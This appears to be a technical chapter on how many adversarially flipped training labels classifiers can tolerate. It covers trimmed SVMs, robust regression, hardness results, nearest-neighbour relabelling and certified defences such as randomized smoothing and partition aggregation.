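In *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda worked out how many bad examples a trimmed SVM tolerates. With $n$ training examples, it minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert f\rVert^2-(\nu-\mu)\rho+\frac1n\sum_i\eta_i\max\big(0,\ \rho-y_i(f(x_i)+b)\big).$$

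The score is $f(x)+b$, and $\rho$ is the margin the learner aims for. Each $\eta_i$ is 1 if the learner keeps example $i$ and 0 if not, and the learner may discard at most $\mu n$ examples. For a given classifier, this means sorting the examples from worst fitted to best, ignoring the first $\mu n$ and penalising the average misfit of the next $(\nu-\mu)n$. The fit therefore depends mainly on those $(\nu-\mu)n$ examples.

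Let $r$ be the minority ratio of the clean data, and suppose $\mu<r/2$. Then $f$ stays bounded, whichever $\mu n$ examples the adversary replaces, if and only if

$$\nu-\mu\le 2(r-2\mu).$$

This condition comes from counting the kept examples in each class. At the optimum, each kept example has a weight of at most $1/n$. The weights add up to $\nu-\mu$, half from each class, so each class must have at least $(\nu-\mu)n/2$ kept examples. The adversary flips $\mu n$ labels of the smaller class, and trimming may then discard $\mu n$ more examples from the same class. That leaves $(r-2\mu)n$ examples, which must be at least $(\nu-\mu)n/2$.

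| Out of 1,000 examples | $r=0.5$, $\mu=0.1$ | $r=0.1$, $\mu=0.04$ |
|---|---|---|
| Minority examples, clean | 500 | 100 |
| Left after the flips | 400 | 60 |
| Left after trimming | 300 | 20 |
| Largest allowed $\nu-\mu$ | 0.6 | 0.04 |

If too few minority examples remain, the objective has no minimum. The learner can set $f$ to zero and increase $b$ and $\rho$ together in favour of the larger class. Examples in the larger class then have zero loss, and the gain in the objective from a bigger margin exceeds the losses on the few minority examples. The classifier then assigns every input to the larger class, which is what breakdown means here. The upper limit of $r/2$ is the same one that applied to the 100 messages ranked by links.

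Even with perfectly balanced classes, $\mu$ must stay below one quarter for the trimmed SVM, because it can lose minority examples both to the adversary and to its own trimming. A majority vote on a single group discards no examples and tolerates almost one half.

The proof's worst case uses only label flips, so an adversary who can also move inputs can do no more harm to $f$. Moving inputs can weaken the guarantee for the intercept $b$ when the kernel is unbounded, as in an ordinary linear classifier. If the adversary only flips labels, the inputs stay in place, and a strict inequality in the condition is enough to keep $b$ bounded as well.

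Kanamori and colleagues describe the breakdown point under these conditions as exactly $\mu$. To show that it is no higher, they construct a dataset with a minority ratio barely above $2\mu$, on which one more flip causes breakdown. On other datasets the same count allows more flips, up to

$$n\left(r-\frac{\mu+\nu}{2}\right).$$

With balanced classes, $\mu=0.1$ and $\nu=0.3$, that is 30% of the labels. With no trimming and $\nu=0.2$, it is 40%, so the ordinary SVM is more robust by this measure. Yet in the toy example by Zhao and colleagues, a single outlier ruined the ordinary SVM even though its coefficients stayed bounded. The theorem can rule out settings that can lose a class, but it doesn't show that trimming improves the classifier.

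A defender also has to choose $\mu$ and $\nu$ without knowing the clean value of $r$. If the adversary has flipped fewer than half of the smaller class's share, the observed minority ratio $r'$ lies between $r/2$ and $3r/2$. A company that sees 15% spam in its training set can then infer a true share between 10% and 30%. To be safe, it would assume 10% and keep $\mu$ below 5%.

### Tests on spirals and on flipped labels

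Kanamori and colleagues checked the condition on 200 points arranged in spirals. They replaced a share $\mu$ of the points, all from the positive class, with random outliers, and gave the learner the true value of $\mu$. They ran each setting 30 times and recorded the largest coefficients and the worst test error. With a curved boundary, the coefficients became large when $\nu-\mu$ exceeded $2(r-2\mu)$, and the test error approached 50%. Straight boundaries cannot separate the spirals even on clean data, so their error rates are of little use for checking the condition. Random outliers are a milder test than the worst case in the theorem.

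Their accuracy tests did flip labels, on randomly chosen training examples from the smaller class in five datasets. They then tuned each method by cross-validation on the corrupted labels. The table gives average test errors for straight boundaries at the highest flip rate they tried on each dataset. The last column is roughly the error from assigning every example to the larger class.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary SVM | Ramp-loss SVM | Trimmed SVM | Trimmed SVM, no flips | Larger class only |
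|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 15% | 34.5% | 33.9% | 32.9% | 25.8% | 46.6% |
| Breast cancer | 15% | 14.8% | 12.0% | 13.6% | 3.3% | 34.5% |
| Diabetes | 15% | 35.1% | 34.9% | 33.8% | 23.7% | 34.9% |
| Spam | 15% | 25.6% | 24.0% | 20.1% | 8.3% | 39.4% |
| Satellite images | 10% | 16.1% | 16.1% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 23.4% |

Trimming raised accuracy by one to six percentage points on all five datasets, recovering only part of the accuracy lost to the flips. On the diabetes data, flipping 15% of all labels means flipping 43% of the smaller class, close to the theoretical ceiling of one half. At that level, none of the three methods did much better than predicting that everyone is healthy.

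The advantage was less consistent with curved boundaries. On the breast cancer data with 15% flipped, the trimmed SVM had an error of 16.0% and the ordinary one 15.0%. The trimmed SVM also did not reliably outperform the ordinary one when Kanamori and colleagues tuned the methods on a single validation set instead of by cross-validation. A determined adversary would also choose which minority labels to flip, so these figures are probably optimistic.

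### Regression with corrupted responses

In regression, the closest counterpart to a label flip is a changed response with its input left alone. Least trimmed squares handles this by choosing the coefficients $w$ together with a set $S$ of $(1-\beta)n$ examples to keep, so as to minimise

$$\sum_{i\in S}(y_i-w^{\top}x_i)^2 .$$

*Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) analyses TORRENT, a simple algorithm for this problem. TORRENT fits all the data, keeps the $(1-\beta)n$ examples with the smallest errors, refits, and repeats. Legendre proposed rejecting equations whose errors were too large to be admissible in his 1805 work on least squares.

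Their adversary sees all the data and changes up to a share $\beta$ of the responses. If the other responses follow the true coefficients exactly, TORRENT recovers those coefficients to any desired accuracy, provided that

$$(1+\sqrt2)\,\Lambda_\beta<\lambda_{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\Lambda_\beta$ is the largest eigenvalue that $\sum x_ix_i^{\top}$ can have when summed over a share $\beta$ of the examples, and $\lambda_{1-\beta}$ is the smallest eigenvalue it can have over a share $1-\beta$. Roughly, the condition requires that no small group of inputs outweigh the rest in any direction. If the only input is the constant 1, the condition becomes $(1+\sqrt2)\beta<1-\beta$, so TORRENT tolerates about 29% bad responses, compared with nearly 50% for the median.

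For normally distributed inputs, the proof covers corruption below 1/65, or about 1.5%. No algorithm can guarantee recovery from 50%, because the adversary can make half the responses follow a second set of coefficients. TORRENT's true breakdown point is probably well above 1.5%. In an experiment with 50,000 input variables and 40% of the responses corrupted, one variant had lower errors than the best competing solver and was 20 times faster. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019) gives a related method a breakdown point that approaches 1 as the dataset grows. A breakdown point above one half is possible only if the adversary cannot make the corrupted responses follow a second set of coefficients.

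The algorithm can get stuck when one input is too large. Suppose four examples have the input 1 and the response 2, and a fifth has the input 10 and the response 20, so the true slope is 2. The adversary changes the 20 to 0. Least squares through the origin then gives a slope of 0.08, with an error of 1.9 on each correct example and 0.8 on the corrupted one, so trimming one example discards a correct one. Refitting gives a slope of 0.06, and the corrupted example still has the smallest error, so the algorithm never discards it. But the trimmed objective has its global minimum at the true slope, where discarding the fifth example leaves no error.

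Exact recovery does not extend to labels in general, because a yes-or-no label gives much less information about the true coefficients than a response that follows them exactly. A flipped label next to a boundary may look like a correct label for a slightly different boundary.

### Global minima and stationary points

Training a robust SVM can get stuck in the same way. The usual algorithm finds the worst-fitted $\mu n$ examples under the current classifier, cancels their effect, solves the remaining convex problem, and repeats. The objective never rises and there are finitely many sets to discard, so the algorithm eventually stops at a stationary point. Small adjustments there bring no improvement, although discarding a different set might give a much better fit. The 2017 journal version, *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machines*, compares this algorithm with global optimisation.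 In the hardest settings, ten starting points instead of one made a large difference.

The theorem about bounded coefficients partly holds despite this problem. Its proof bounds the best fit for every set of discarded examples, so the best fit after discarding the wrong examples is also bounded, though it may be a bad classifier. Guarantees about the boundary's direction, like the one by Zhao and colleagues for bounded losses, do need the global minimum.

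Finding that minimum is feasible only for small problems. In *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties*, Choi, Cepeda and colleagues (2025) gave a commercial solver the version of the SVM that charges a fixed penalty for every misfitted example. It failed to finish several datasets of 100 points within ten minutes and solved none with 200. Such solvers start with a relaxed problem in which an example can be partly kept and partly ignored. Here the relaxed problem is essentially the ordinary hinge-loss SVM, which does little to narrow the search. Choi and colleagues propose tighter relaxations that handle thousands of examples in seconds and perform about as well as the exact solution, but only when there are few input variables.

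The number of boundaries to check grows with the number of input variables. A straight line can split 200 points with two input variables into two labelled classes in at most 39,802 ways, and a computer can try them all. With 20 input variables, the number can exceed $10^{27}$.

### What no fast algorithm can do

For linear classifiers, strong results limit how much a better algorithm could help. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) shows that even if some simple linear rule agrees with 99% of the labels, finding a linear boundary that agrees with 51% is NP-hard. A fast method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would therefore also solve a large family of problems thought to have no fast solution.

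That result leaves open whether a fast learner could succeed with some other kind of classifier. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) shows that it could not if certain problems about grids of points, which underlie much of modern cryptography, are hard. Under that assumption, no fast algorithm can guarantee an error noticeably below 50% when the flips are adversarial, even if the flipped share is tiny and shrinks slowly as the number of input variables grows.

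Tiegel's theorem implies that a few adversarial flips can stop every fast relabelling rule from repairing random errors. Suppose an adversary has flipped 0.1% of the labels, and coin tosses decided the labels of a further 2% of the examples, leaving half of those wrong. If a fast rule always left noticeably fewer than 1% of all labels wrong, it would get noticeably more than half of the coin-toss examples right. Anyone could then classify new messages that accurately by adding them to the training set with coin-toss labels and reading the revised labels, which the theorem rules out. With unlimited computing power and enough data, the best-fitting boundary would leave only about 0.2% wrong.

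The adversary in these results chooses exactly which labels to flip. Under Massart noise, the adversary only sets each label's probability of flipping, which can depend on the input but never exceeds $\eta$. Until 2019, nobody knew a fast algorithm that could guarantee even 49% error when $\eta$ was 1%. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, found one whose error on the noisy labels is at most $\eta+\varepsilon$ for any small $\varepsilon$, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Its error on the true labels can be up to $2\eta+\varepsilon$.

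They also proved that minimising a single convex loss cannot achieve this. Their algorithm uses a convex loss repeatedly, charging for wrong answers in proportion to their distance from the boundary and giving a smaller credit for right ones. For an input with score $s$, the average loss is

$$(\text{error rate}-\lambda)\,|s|,$$

where $\lambda$ is set close to $\eta$. When $\lambda$ is slightly above $\eta$, the true boundary has an error rate below $\lambda$ everywhere, so its total loss is negative. The fitted boundary does at least as well, so it too must have an error rate below $\lambda$ on some group of inputs, which turns out to lie far from the boundary. The algorithm classifies that group, sets it aside and starts again on the rest. The result is a list of linear rules to apply in order.

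*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) gives a much simpler method for data in which every input lies at least a distance $\gamma$ from the true boundary. The method, Perspectron, processes one example at a time, gives less weight to examples far from its current boundary, and returns a single linear classifier. It needs about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ examples, as few as the best known method for purely random flips. The previous best method that returned a single linear classifier needed about $1/(\gamma^4\varepsilon^3)$, which is 2,000 times as many for $\gamma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

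*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) reviews evidence that an error of $\eta$ is probably close to the best that a fast algorithm can guarantee. This can be much higher than the best possible error when the flips are uneven. If a tenth of the inputs have a flip rate of 10% and the rest have none, only 1% of the labels are wrong. Unlimited computing power would bring the error down to about 1%, but the fast algorithm's guarantee is still 10%.

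Against a full adversary, progress depends on assumptions about the inputs. When the inputs are normally distributed, fast algorithms can come within any chosen factor of the best linear classifier's error, for example reaching 1.1% when the best is 1%. Coming within a small fixed amount $\varepsilon$ of the best error takes much longer. Tiegel also proved that the running time grows roughly like $d$ to the power $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of input variables. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) finds that the problem is hard even in the simpler case where the boundary passes through the origin.

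*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, November 2025) gives the first fast algorithm for inputs made of independent, evenly distributed yes-or-no answers. The algorithm guarantees an error proportional to the best linear classifier's error raised to the power 1/25. This is a theoretical breakthrough but has no practical use yet, since even a best error of 0.01 becomes $0.01^{1/25}$, or about 0.83. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say the exponent can perhaps be improved.

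A proved constant breakdown point can still be very small. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) includes a guarantee against adversarial label flips for linear rules that use only a few of the input variables. The proof allows a flip rate of at most $1/2^{32}$, so the training set would need more than four billion examples for the guarantee to cover even one flip.

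These hardness results apply to the worst possible inputs, and a given training set may be much easier. A defender can also bound the errors of a particular fit without knowing whether it is a global minimum. Suppose the true labels of 1,000 messages follow some linear boundary, and the adversary has flipped at most 50 of them. If training finds a boundary that disagrees with 70 of the observed labels, that boundary misclassifies at most $70+50=120$ messages. The best-fitting boundary would only have lowered this bound to 100.

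## How many flips nearest-neighbour relabelling and certified defences withstand

In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu propose a relabelling rule that compares each training label with the labels of nearby examples rather than fitting a boundary, so we can count how many flips in one neighbourhood defeat it. For classifiers that predict by some kind of vote, similar counting gives a certificate, which is a proof that flipping up to a stated number of training labels cannot change a given prediction.

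### Ten neighbours and a threshold

The rule has two settings, a number of neighbours $k$ and a threshold $\eta$ between 0.5 and 1. It treats each training example in three steps:

1. Find the $k$ other training examples with the nearest inputs, by ordinary straight-line distance.
2. Find the most common label among them, and the share of the $k$ neighbours that have it.
3. If that share is at least $\eta$, give the example this label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

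The example's own label has no vote. The defender can run the rule once or repeat it until no label changes.

When $k=10$ and $\eta=0.6$, an example whose ten neighbours all truly belong to its class still gets the right label if the adversary flips four of them, because the six correct labels just reach the threshold. If five are flipped, neither label reaches 60%, so the rule leaves the example's label unchanged, whether it is correct or flipped. If six are flipped, the rule assigns the wrong label, even if the adversary did not flip the example's own label.

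| Threshold $\eta$ | Flipped neighbours (of 10) with a correct repair | Label left alone | Wrong label written in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0–4 | 5 | 6–10 |
| 0.8 | 0–2 | 3–7 | 8–10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1–9 | 10 |

A higher relabelling threshold protects correct labels, but it also means an adversary needs fewer flips to keep a flipped label from being corrected. At best, the rule withstands flipped labels in just under half of a neighbourhood, the same fraction as the median.

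A nearest-neighbour rule withstands fewer flipped labels when it uses fewer neighbours. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a 1972 rule by Wilson that removes any example whose label differs from the majority among its three nearest neighbours. Flipping the labels of two of those neighbours is enough to make the rule discard a correctly labelled example.

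### A newsletter among 10,000 messages

Half of a neighbourhood can be a very small part of a dataset. Suppose that 10,000 messages include 20 identical issues of a spam newsletter, far from every other message, and that the software picks ten neighbours for each issue, breaking ties by taking the issues that come first in the file. The adversary flips the labels of the first six. Each of the other 14 issues now has six flipped labels among its ten neighbours, so the rule relabels it "legitimate". Each flipped issue has five flipped neighbours and five correct ones, so its label stays wrong. Flipping six labels, or 0.06% of the dataset, has produced 20 wrong labels.

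The defender can do better by counting the labels of all 19 other issues. With $k=19$ and $\eta=0.5$, the rule repairs any nine flips, the most that any rule can guarantee here. With ten flips, or 0.1% of the dataset, each issue has nine neighbours that share its label and ten that don't. The rule therefore reverses all 20 labels, which leaves ten wrong, and running it again changes them back. No other choice of $k$ and $\eta$ would help, because ten flips produce the same file whichever class the newsletter belongs to.

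If $k$ is too large, relabelling can introduce errors even without an adversary. Suppose $k=50$, $\eta=0.6$ and the nearest messages outside the newsletter are legitimate. Each issue then has 19 spam neighbours and 31 legitimate ones, so 62% of its neighbours are legitimate and the rule mislabels the whole newsletter as legitimate. The best $k$ depends on the size of the smallest genuine cluster, which the defender usually doesn't know.

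### Tests on tumours, digits and spam

Paudice and colleagues tested the rule on three datasets with a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss. They averaged results over ten random splits, each with 100 examples for training, 100 for validation and the rest for testing. Their attack flips one label at a time. At each step it retrains the classifier once for every label it could flip next, and keeps the flip that most increases the loss on held-out data. Choosing 20 flips takes 1,810 training runs. The defender used $\eta=0.5$ and picked $k$ using the validation set, whose labels the adversary could not change.

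| Dataset | Examples | Input variables | Error with 20% flipped, no defence | Error with 20% flipped, after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 2.8 times the clean error | about the clean error |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 6.0 times | very slightly above it |
| Spambase | 4,100 | 54 | 4.5 times | about the clean error |

When no labels were flipped, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because the rule changed some correct labels. On the breast cancer data, a larger $k$ worked better when many labels were wrong, and a smaller $k$ was slightly better when few or none were. The threshold $\eta$ mattered more than $k$. Higher values made the defence less effective because the rule changed fewer labels, while lower values slightly reduced accuracy on clean data.

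These are good results, but the attack did not take the defence into account. An adversary who only wants to damage a linear classifier tends to flip labels far from the boundary, where nearly all the neighbours are correct and repair is easiest. This is why Paudice and colleagues expected the rule to work. An adversary who knew the rule would put the flips next to each other, and 20 flips can fill two neighbourhoods of ten. Paudice and colleagues leave attacks by colluding points to future work. Their tests are therefore evidence that the rule repairs scattered flips, but not that it withstands 20% flipped labels in the worst case.

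### From neighbourhoods to certificates

The same vote can classify a new input directly. Suppose that $s_a$ of the $k$ nearest training examples have the winning label $a$ and $s_b$ have the runner-up $b$. Changing one neighbour's label from $a$ to $b$ narrows the gap by two, so an adversary needs about half the gap. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) gives the number as $\lceil (s_a-s_b)/2\rceil$, rounding up. If ties go against the winner, Jia and colleagues prove that the prediction survives any

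$$\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

corrupted examples, even if the adversary also adds examples, deletes them or changes their inputs. A vote of eight to two survives two flips, and a third makes it a tie.

If a prediction from $n$ training labels is certified against $\rho$ flips, changing it takes at least $\rho+1$ flips, or a fraction $(\rho+1)/n$ of the labels. This fraction is a lower bound on the breakdown point, where breakdown means that this one prediction changes. A defender can compute the certificate from labels that may already be flipped. If at most $\rho$ of them are, the prediction is the same as it would have been with clean labels, though it may still be wrong. A defender can also relabel the training inputs with their certified predictions, so that each new label has its own guarantee.

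Studies usually report certified accuracy at $\rho$ flips, the share of test examples that a classifier gets right with a guarantee that $\rho$ flips can't change the prediction. Jia and colleagues used $k=5{,}000$ neighbours on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. With that $k$, even a unanimous vote withstands only 2,499 flips, or 4.2% of the dataset. Increasing $k$ raises this limit but makes the classifier less accurate on clean data.

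Certified accuracy is normally calculated as if the adversary could choose a new set of flips for every test example, which is too pessimistic for a company that trains its filter once. Jia and colleagues get a tighter bound for a variant in which every training example within a fixed distance votes. If two test inputs have different predicted labels, a training example can supply a winning vote for only one of them, so an adversary must divide its corruptions between the two to remove winning votes from both. With 1,000 corrupted examples on MNIST, accounting for this raised certified accuracy by 15.1%.

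### Smoothing over random labels

Most classifiers do not predict by voting, so *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) creates a vote by adding random label flips. Each training label is flipped independently with probability $q$, and in principle a separate classifier is trained for every possible pattern of flips. The classifiers then vote on the new input, with each vote weighted by the probability of its pattern. If $q$ is close to one half, a few hundred adversarial flips barely change the distribution of the noisy datasets, so they can barely change the vote.

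Let $p$ be the winning class's share of the vote. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that no set of $r$ flips can change the winner as long as

$$r\le\frac{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}} .$$

A vote share of 99% certifies four flips at $q=0.3$ and 80 flips at $q=0.45$. With more noise, the same majority certifies more flips, but large majorities are harder to get because each classifier learns from less accurate labels.

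Certifying 500 flips at $q=0.45$ requires the losing class to have less than about one vote in two billion. That share is too small to establish by training classifiers and counting their votes. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use regularised least squares on fixed features, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them bound the vote share with a formula, without random sampling. A tighter version of the bound certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote share but takes much more computation.

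Their main test was telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, using 13,007 training images and features from a network trained on the other eight digits. The table compares certified accuracy with the accuracy of an undefended network under attack.

| Flips | Share of labels | Undefended, under attack | Certified, $q=0.3$ | Certified, $q=0.4$ | Certified, $q=0.45$ | Certified, $q=0.475$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
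| 1 | under 0.01% | 99.0% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 78.6% | 72.9% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 91.6% | 89.2% | 82.5% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| 500 | 3.8% | 46.7% | 74.7% | 71.5% | 70.0% | 68.7% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 15.0% | 57.3% | 62.8% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| 2,000 | 15.4% | 0.7% | 40.9% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 63.8% |

At 500 flips, the undefended network's accuracy falls to 46.7%, while smoothing has a certified accuracy of 70.0% at $q=0.45$ and 74.7% at $q=0.3$. The stronger noise does better only at higher flip counts, and it lowers accuracy considerably. At $q=0.45$, the classifier is correct and certified against a single flip on only 78.6% of the test images, whereas the undefended network classifies 99.1% correctly without an attack.

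A better attack could push the undefended network's accuracy below 46.7%, but no attack with 500 flips can push the smoothed classifier below its certified accuracy. Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked each test image separately, so a single set of 500 flips used against all the images would probably do less damage to the undefended network than the table suggests. Their attacks on the smoothed classifier brought its accuracy to within ten points of the certified level, so the certificates are not very loose.

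A classifier that always answers "1" would score about 50% however many training labels were flipped, so 63.8% at 2,000 flips is only modestly better than that, and 40.9% is worse. Certified accuracy falls much sooner on harder data. With 25,000 film reviews, the best certified accuracy at 100 flips, or 0.4% of the labels, was 53.9%. Smoothing compared more favourably with an undefended network on a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. An attack with at most 23 flips could change the undefended network's prediction for more than 99% of the test images, while smoothing certified 81.3% of the test images against the same number of flips.

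### Voting over disjoint parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get their voters by splitting the training set. In the version for label flips, they first learn features from all the training inputs without using labels. They then sort the inputs, deal them into $N$ disjoint parts, train one classifier on the labels in each part, and take a majority vote. Because the sorting ignores labels, a flip cannot move an example to another part, so it affects only one classifier and changes at most one vote.

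Suppose the winning class has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up $n_b$. After $\rho$ flips the winner still has at least $n_a-\rho$ votes and the runner-up has at most $n_b+\rho$. The winner stays level or ahead as long as $n_a-\rho\ge n_b+\rho$, which means that the certificate covers

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_a-n_b}{2}\right\rfloor$$

flips. If ties go to the runner-up, one vote comes off the gap before halving. With 1,000 parts and a vote of 800 to 100, the prediction survives 350 flips.

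The certificate cannot exceed $N/2$, so a defender who wants large certificates needs many parts, and each classifier then has few labels to learn from. In the table, the median is the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. CIFAR-10 and the full MNIST each have ten classes, and the traffic signs have 43.

| Dataset | Parts | Labels per part | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified flips | Share of labels |
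|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 | 0.8% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 0.8% |
| Traffic signs | 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 | 0.4% |

Voting can be accurate even when the individual classifiers are weak. With MNIST split into 3,000 parts, each classifier learns from 20 labels and is right 58% of the time, but the vote is right 94% of the time. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, the median certificate is already at its ceiling of 25 flips, so the number of voters limits robustness there.

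Levine and Feizi also certified a version against adversaries who can insert and delete examples. On CIFAR-10, its best median was nine insertions or deletions, compared with 392 label flips for the flip-only version. When the inputs are untrusted, the classifiers can't share features learned from the whole dataset, so each must learn from its own small part. Much of the robustness to flips therefore comes from the assumption that the adversary can't change the inputs.

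### Exact certificates for very wide networks

The partition count assumes that a single flipped label can ruin the classifier trained on its part, which is often far too pessimistic. An exact certificate gives the smallest number of flips that changes a prediction. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) derived the first exact certificate for neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*.

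They rely on an approximation called the neural tangent kernel. It measures the similarity of two inputs by how similarly the network's outputs for them respond to small changes in its weights:

$$Q(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f(x')\big],$$

where the average runs over random initial weights $\theta$. As the layers become infinitely wide, training the network on a regularised hinge loss becomes equivalent to fitting an SVM with this similarity. An SVM's fit is a convex problem with known conditions for the optimum, so Sabanayagam and colleagues could write the adversary's choice of flips and the learner's response as a single integer program. The program has three yes-or-no variables for each labelled example, and the solving time can grow exponentially with their number.

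The tests used graph neural networks, which classify items such as scientific papers from their contents and citation links. On two classes of the Cora-ML citation data, with 20 training labels, one flip left certified accuracy at 79.1% for the most robust network and 52.8% for another. A network that ignored the links fell to 22.7%. Four flips, or 20% of the labels, were enough to change any single prediction by any of the networks. Because the certificates are exact, such an attack exists for the infinitely wide network.

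However, changing each prediction takes a different set of flips. When Sabanayagam and colleagues allowed only one set of four flips for all the test items, more than 40% of predictions stayed the same in every network they plotted that used the links. This share hardly fell as the proportion of labels flipped rose from about 15% to 30%, and they don't know why. The reason may be that a few flips can push every prediction into one class, but changing the predictions that were already in that class takes many more.

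*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, by Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, removes the integer program. An SVM gives each training example a weight between 0 and some limit $C$, and the weights normally depend on the labels. If

$$C\,\max_i\sum_j |Q(x_i,x_j)|\le 1,$$

raising any weight never worsens the fit, whatever the labels are, so every weight can sit at the limit. The SVM then becomes a weighted form of the nearest-neighbour vote, in which each label counts in proportion to its input's similarity to the new one. This is why the simple count of flips described earlier is exact. On CIFAR-10, some test images kept their certificates at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi certified none beyond 500, the ceiling for 1,000 parts.

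Mohgaonkar and colleagues also calculated how many flips each classifier in a partition vote actually withstands. With strongly regularised classifiers on CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. With weak regularisation, more parts still helped. Levine and Feizi got a higher median, 392, with different classifiers. The result is therefore a reason to avoid very fine splits when the classifiers are robust, but it doesn't support using ten parts in general.

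The CIFAR-10 network in these tests had one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, and it worked on features that another network had learned without labels. Its output is therefore a linear function of those features, so calling this a certificate for a neural network overstates the result. The equivalence with an SVM is also exact only at infinite width. If the narrowest layer has width $w$, the outputs differ by at most order $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$ with high probability. Ignoring constants, that is 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million. Another method bounds every training step of a finite network, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues found its certificates much weaker on CIFAR-10.

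### How close the certificates come to one half

Most of these certificates stop at around 1% or 2% of the labels. No rule can guarantee to undo the flips once an adversary has changed about half of one class's labels, which is far less than half of the dataset when there are many classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the limit is about 2,500 flips, or 5% of the dataset. A median certificate of 392 flips is about a sixth of what might be possible. For the traffic signs, half of an average class is 456 images, so 176 certified flips is about 39% of the limit.

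The remaining gap comes partly from loose certificates, as the exact counts for partition votes show. It also comes from the fragility of the models themselves, since flipping 23 labels among 1,800 photographs was enough to change almost any prediction of an undefended network.

Levine and Feizi certified a classifier for the digits 1 and 7 against flips to almost half of its training labels. They grouped the 13,007 training images into two clusters without looking at the labels, then used the labels only to decide which cluster was which digit, with each label counting as one vote. Each prediction withstands 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels, and the classifier gets 95.5% of the test images right. The certificate falls short of one half because 551 of the training labels disagree with the clustering before any flips.

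This classifier is so robust because it considers only two possible labellings, much like a defender who knows that all the examples belong to one class but not which. The drawback is that it makes the same mistakes however many correct labels it receives. On data whose classes do not form separate clusters, the same method could certify nearly as many flips for predictions that are mostly wrong.

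## Why the guarantees do not carry over to deep networks

A deep network usually has more weights than training examples and, unlike the clustering classifier for the digits 1 and 7, can fit any labelling of those examples. Several theorems still guarantee networks some protection against bad data, including one with a breakdown point of one half, but most give no useful guarantee against adversarial flips. Of the two that do, one requires neatly clustered data and the other requires a training method that nobody can run.

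### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10's training set with a random one and trained several standard networks on the result. The table shows how well the networks fitted these labels and how well the same networks classified new images after training on the true labels. None of these runs used a penalty on the weights.

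| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% |
| One fully connected hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a learner restricted to simple functions would have shown a high training error on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also randomized only part of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error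 rate of random guessing among ten classes.

A network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ inputs with $d$ variables each. The network projects the inputs onto a direction along which they have distinct positions $z_1<z_2<\dots<z_n$. It has $n$ hidden units, and unit $j$ outputs $\max(0,z-b_j)$ for an input at position $z$, with the threshold $b_j$ just below $z_j$. Only the first unit is active at the first input, only the first two at the second, and so on. The output weights can therefore be set in order, each correcting the output for one more input without changing it for the earlier ones. The direction takes $d$ weights, and the thresholds and output weights take $n$ each. For CIFAR-10 the total is about 103,000, a sixteenth of what the small Inception network has.

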